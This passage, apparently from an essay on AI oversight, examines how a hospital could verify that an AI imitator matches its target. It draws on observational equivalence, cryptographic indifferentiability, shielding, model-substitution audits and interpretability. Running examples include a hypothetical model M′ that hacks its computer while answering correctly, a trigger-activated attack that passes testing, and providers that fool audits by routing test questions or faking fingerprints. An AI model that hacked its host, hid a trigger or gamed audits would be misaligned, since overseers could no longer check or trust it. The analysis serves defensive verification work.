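Harnad favours T3 because we judge each other's minds by what people can do, without examining their brains. That is a reasonable argument about minds, but a hospital can't use it to work out which differences are dangerous.

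Query equivalence is a strict form of T2 for one particular person. HCH has no body, so it can't be compared at T3. The program M′, which hacks its computer before answering, would finally fail to match the pharmacist at T5. But every harmless program would fail too, so the director couldn't learn anything about the hack from the failure.

### What a surrounding program can observe

Computer scientists can say precisely how much a comparison covers. They call two pieces of program *observationally equivalent* if replacing one with the other never changes the result of any surrounding program. If C is a program with a gap in it, and C[f] is the same program with f in the gap, then f and g are equivalent when C[f] and C[g] give the same result for every C that the language allows.

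Mason and Talcott (2019), in *Reasoning about Effects*, point out that it is usually enough to compare whether C[f] and C[g] finish. If f returns 3 and g returns 4, for instance, some surrounding program C runs forever when it receives 3 and stops when it receives 4, so C[f] never finishes and C[g] does.

As a language gets richer, surrounding programs can detect more differences between pieces of code, so fewer equivalences hold. *A Robust Graph-Based Approach to Observational Equivalence* (Ghica, Muroya and Waugh Ambridge, 2019) gives the example of a function that ignores its input and returns 0. Applying it to 100 is normally equivalent to writing 0, but if the language lets programs measure how much memory something takes up, a surrounding program can distinguish the two.

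An example from Mason and Talcott is closer to the hospital's problem. A program has two references to memory cells and wants to know whether they point to the same cell:

1. It saves the contents of both.
2. It writes "no" through the first reference and then "yes" through the second.
3. It reads the first. If it finds "yes", the two references point to the same cell.
4. It restores the original contents.

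A program can test whether two references point to the same location by writing temporary values through them and then restoring the original contents. If nothing else is running, no surrounding program can distinguish this test from a direct comparison of the references. A program running at the same time could read the temporary values, or overwrite them and spoil the result. Similarly, an imitator that changes a file and restores it before answering might be harmless on its own server but cause errors on a server where 900 copies share the file.

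Ghica and colleagues generalise the definition by adding two settings. One determines which surrounding programs count, and the other determines how the numbers of steps must compare. For example, we can require the replacement to give the same result in no more steps than the original. These settings let us state a wider comparison exactly, but somebody still has to choose them, just as somebody had to choose the observer in Gurevich and Huggins's strictest definition.

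### Where the system ends

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats the division between an agent and its environment as something we impose on the world. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of ways the agent could be, a set of ways the environment could be, and a function that maps each combination to the possible world that results. We can put many different frames on the same set of worlds.

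For example, the agent could be the hospital's whole server. It answers yes or no, and it either attacks a neighbouring machine or leaves it alone. The attack works only if that machine lacks a security update.

| The server | Neighbour updated | Neighbour not updated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes, leaves it alone | Yes, neighbour runs | Yes, neighbour runs |
| Answers yes, attacks it | Yes, neighbour runs | Yes, neighbour fails |
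| Answers no, leaves it alone | No, neighbour runs | No, neighbour runs |
| Answers no, attacks it | No, neighbour runs | No, neighbour fails |

Garrabrant replaces outputs with *controllables*. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The server controls whether the answer is yes. It can prevent the neighbour from failing but can't guarantee that the neighbour fails, so it doesn't control whether that happens. If we delete the column for the updated neighbour, the server controls that too.

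We can also describe the worlds more coarsely, leaving out the neighbour. Each row with an attack then becomes identical to the row with the same answer and no attack. The query boundary is one such description, so M and M′ look the same through it. Or we can count only the choice of answer as the agent's and treat the attack as part of the environment. The agent then has two rows and no way to prevent an attack.

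With the frames, there is no need to argue about whether an attack or waste heat is "really" an output. But the director still has to choose which frame to use and how much detail her worlds should include. The frames also describe only what an agent could do. M and M′ might run on identical servers with identical options, and the director needs to know that one of them chooses to attack.

### Comparing a real system with an ideal one

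Cryptographers often have to compare a real program with an ideal that has no internal parts, as HCH's imitator does. One such ideal is the *random oracle* R, an imaginary function that gives a fresh random answer to every new input and the same answer whenever an input is repeated. Engineers replace R with a hash function H built from a smaller component f. An attacker can run f directly, but R has no component to run.

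Maurer, Renner and Holenstein dealt with this mismatch in 2004 with a condition called *indifferentiability*. It requires an efficient program S, the *simulator*, that can stand in for f using only the answers of R, so that no observer can distinguish

(H, f) from (R, S).

If there is such a simulator, an attacker learns nothing from f that someone couldn't have faked using the ideal's answers.

With the same idea, the director might not have to invent a running time for HCH. She would ask whether someone who saw only HCH's answers could fake convincing readings of the imitator's time and heat. If so, the readings reveal nothing that the answers don't. However, this test covers only what the heat reveals, and a server could start a fire without revealing anything about anyone's questions.

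*Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) showed that an indifferentiable hash function cannot always safely replace the random oracle in a larger system, although cryptographers had widely believed it could. The counterexample is a scheme for checking that a company is still storing a file. Suppose a hospital gives the company a huge file of records, B. Each month the hospital sends a new random number, c, and the company must return H(B, c), the hash of the file followed by the number. The hospital checks this against an answer it worked out in advance. If H were a random oracle, the company would have to keep B to answer correctly.

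Many real hash functions read their input from start to finish and keep only a short running summary. So the company can process B once, save a summary of perhaps 64 bytes, and delete the file. When c arrives, the company continues hashing from the summary and gets the right answer. This works even with hash functions that satisfy indifferentiability.

The proof of safe replacement doesn't cover this case because the case involves two separated parties: the company when it receives the file, and the company a month later, when it has only the 64 bytes. To fake f for the later party, the simulator has to store the file it got from the earlier party. The later party then benefits from stored data it isn't supposed to have. The problem doesn't arise with a single observer who can remember everything. Ristenpart and colleagues defined a stronger condition that covers separated parties, but they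 showed that practical hash functions can't meet it.

The parties are also separated when an imitator has 900 copies and the staff using it can't share everything they know. So a proof that no single observer could distinguish the imitator from HCH would need further work before the hospital could rely on it.

### Keeping effects inside

Shielding avoids the problem of HCH's missing profile, because an effect that can't get out doesn't have to match anything. It also satisfies the earlier induction result's premise that the system influences later messages only through its answers. The director could put the server in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, disconnect it from the network, and release every answer after the same delay.

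Some effects can't be contained. A server that draws 500 watts must release 500 watts of heat. The hospital can stop the heat from varying with the questions by keeping the server equally busy constantly, but it then pays for full power even when nobody asks anything. Similarly, if answers take between 2 and 15 seconds, hiding the differences means making everyone wait 15 seconds.

Programmers can also write software whose timing doesn't reveal secrets. Suppose a program returns dose a if a patient has a confidential diagnosis and dose b otherwise. Let s be 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for the rest. A careful programmer might write

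r = s × a + (1 − s) × b,

which does the same arithmetic for everyone. If a is 5 and b is 10, the result is 5 when s is 1 and 10 when s is 0. But a compiler, the program that translates this into machine instructions, may notice that it can skip some of the work by checking s first. The translated program gives the same doses but can take a different amount of time for patients with the diagnosis.

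This can happen even if someone has proved the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that a translated program behaves as the original allows. Behaviour here means the program's exchanges with the outside world and whether it finishes, not how long it takes, so the shortcut counts as a correct translation.

Barthe and colleagues added timing protection to a modified version of CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020). They record which branches a program takes and which memory addresses it uses. A program is *constant-time* in their sense if any two runs that differ only in secret data produce the same record. They prove that the translation of a constant-time program is also constant-time. The translation doesn't have to take the same time as the original, so one that is ten times faster can still pass.

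The guarantee covers only what the record includes. Some chips take longer to multiply certain numbers, and many start on instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, but this kind of record shows neither effect. Requiring a program to be constant-time also doesn't rule out M′. If M′ hacks its computer in the same way for every patient, the hack reveals nothing about any of them, so M′ can still be constant-time.

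The most serious drawback of a shield is that it makes the model less useful. The hospital wants its model to read laboratory results and book tests, but both require a connection that the shield is meant to block. The shield also can't block the model's answers or prevent harm to any minds inside the computation.

### How people check copies now

Customers who pay for a particular AI model can't see whether the provider is running that model or a cheaper substitute. Auditors usually have to work it out from the answers. Their task is easier than the director's because they can often run a reference copy of the advertised model.

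Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from the provider and from the reference copy and ask whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. They count the positions at which two answers contain the same word or character. If k is that number, y and y′ are answers from the reference, and z and z′ are answers from the provider, the distance between the two sources is

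E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median chance of detecting a changed model was 77.4%. The changes included *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money, and hidden watermarks in the text. Tests of 31 commercial services in summer 2024 flagged 11. The method was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16.

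The distance used by Gao and colleagues can also miss a difference however many samples are drawn, because it compares each position separately. Suppose the reference answers "warfarin low" half the time and "aspirin high" the other half, while the provider answers "warfarin high" half the time and "aspirin low" the other half. Two answers from the same source are equally likely to match at both positions or at neither, so they average one match. A reference answer and a provider answer always match at exactly one position. The distance adds the averages for the two sources and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the provider never gives any of the reference's answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for different distributions, but they use it because more complete measures need many more samples.

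A dishonest provider can also make detection harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a provider used a quantized model for only 20% of requests, this kind of test did no better than chance. Trained text classifiers distinguished quantized models from the originals correctly between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

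Honest providers also make detection harder, because they use different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by looking for individual replies that would be surprising from the advertised model. Suppose the model would write "tablet" 90% of the time and "capsule" 10% of the time at each of 25 places in a reply. It would write "capsule" 2.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.5. A reply that uses "capsule" eight times is therefore (8 − 2.5)/1.5, or about 3.7, standard deviations above average.

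The method first adjusts its estimate of the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, so that the replies as a whole are about as surprising as they should be. It then counts the replies whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above average. The auditor flags the provider if it finds more of these than the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

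In 13 of 16 cases, Mei and colleagues' test had a probability of at least 0.69 of detecting, with 200 requests, a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that they classed as honest, based mainly on the providers' own information and a short test. But in one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, the detection probability never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and substitution 25% of the time. A company was testing its own method, which beat rival methods that the company had adapted itself, including a version of Gao and colleagues' test.

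Auditors can learn much more if the provider shares the random seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.0, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the answer should be "yes", even though other seeds sometimes produce "no". If the provider reports "no", the auditor records a gap of 0.2. Rounding differences between computers cause some small gaps, but the auditor can look for large gaps or too many small ones.

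In tests of the method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It had trouble detecting the smallest changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, when one of the models ran on several kinds of hardware.

A shared seed would also help catch the earlier daemon that copied a secret file by choosing between "twice a day" and "every twelve hours". The seed fixes the wording, so a choice that depended on a file missing from the auditor's computer would cause mismatches. But the pharmacist has no seed or reference copy. The director can't even ask her the same question ten times and get ten independent answers, because she would remember the first.

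### Looking inside

Some auditors ask for evidence from inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed *fingerprints* of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Two tokens were enough to identify a heavily quantized model. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards, and send perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore show that the model could process the text without showing that it wrote it.

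Cryptographic proofs can establish that a provider ran a particular computation, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after about 23 days of preparation.

A lower-overhead option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small model handling 64 requests at once. Total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the average wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The certificate is good evidence of which program is running, but if the hospital has installed M′, it will only confirm that M′ is running.

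The director would therefore need to understand the program as well as identify it. To understand a neural network, researchers often replace part of it with a *transcoder*, a simpler approximation that they can read and that is trained to give the same outputs as the original part. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can compute those outputs in a different way, so the director could again have matching outputs without a faithful copy.

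In Olah's example, the original network returns the absolute value of each number it receives. The training data often included the input (1, 1, 1), with zeros elsewhere, and the transcoder learned a special component for this case. A simplified version of the component adds the three numbers, subtracts 2 and, if the result is positive, returns it in all three positions. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the first input rises to 1.1, the original returns (1.1, 1, 1) but the component returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A researcher who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original network had memorised this input.

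Olah removed the memorised case by training the transcoder to match the network's *Jacobian* as well as its outputs. The Jacobian measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He describes the results as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them. The method can't detect every difference in mechanism, because two programs that agree on every input have the same Jacobian even if they work differently.

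Better tools might let the director find a hack, or a plan to deceive her, without comparing the model to anything, as the overseer in Hubinger's proposal does. But she can't expect a distilled imitator to reason as HCH does, and she can't learn everything from the network's parameters. They don't show what radio waves the chip gives off, just as the circuit diagram of the evolved radio wouldn't have shown the PCs next to it.

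### Setting limits instead

The hospital could still require the model to give the target's answers but replace the rest of the comparison with limits. For example, the model might have to answer within 15 seconds, use no more than half a watt-hour of energy per answer, and write only to its own folder. These limits make sense even if the target is HCH, because they don't refer to the target's physical profile. The pharmacist would fail the time limit, so a model that passes doesn't match her speed, but the hospital doesn't need it to.

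If 900 copies each answer 86,400 questions a day at half a watt-hour per answer, they use 38,880 kilowatt-hours a day, so the hospital also needs a limit on total energy use. Answering too quickly can also be a fault. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's delay let her see a new laboratory result, so the hospital might need a rule that the model waits for any results that are due.

M′ can hack its computer within a time limit, so a rule against changing other programs would be more useful than the limit, provided somebody can enforce it.

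The earlier result about small errors shows what limits can guarantee. Suppose again that, after the same history, the two systems' answers differ with probability at most ε. Now suppose also that the imitator's side effects change the next message from the world with probability at most η. Over n steps, the chance that anything in the two histories differs is at most n(ε + η), so an event with probability p under the target has probability at most

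p + n(ε + η)

under the imitator. If the director also cares about the heating in another building, she can count its thermometer readings among the messages. With ε and η both at 0.0001, the extra probability over 200 steps is at most 0.04.

This is weaker than a certificate of sameness, but it applies to real machines and doesn't require HCH to have any hardware. Showing that η is small enough is difficult. Over a day of 86,400 answers, an η of 0.0001 guarantees nothing, since nη is more than 8. An η of one in ten million would reduce nη to about 0.009, but to establish an η that small by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the director would need about 30 million trials without a disturbance. At one second per trial, this would take one copy 347 days, or 900 copies a little over nine hours.

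Even then, she would need to be able to notice a disturbance, and the tests would have to resemble the wards. A program that attacks only when it reads a particular patient's name could pass all 30 million. To rule that out, she needs something other than a count of trials, such as a shield that would stop the attack, an inspection that would find it, or an argument like Cohen and Hutter's that training wouldn't produce it.
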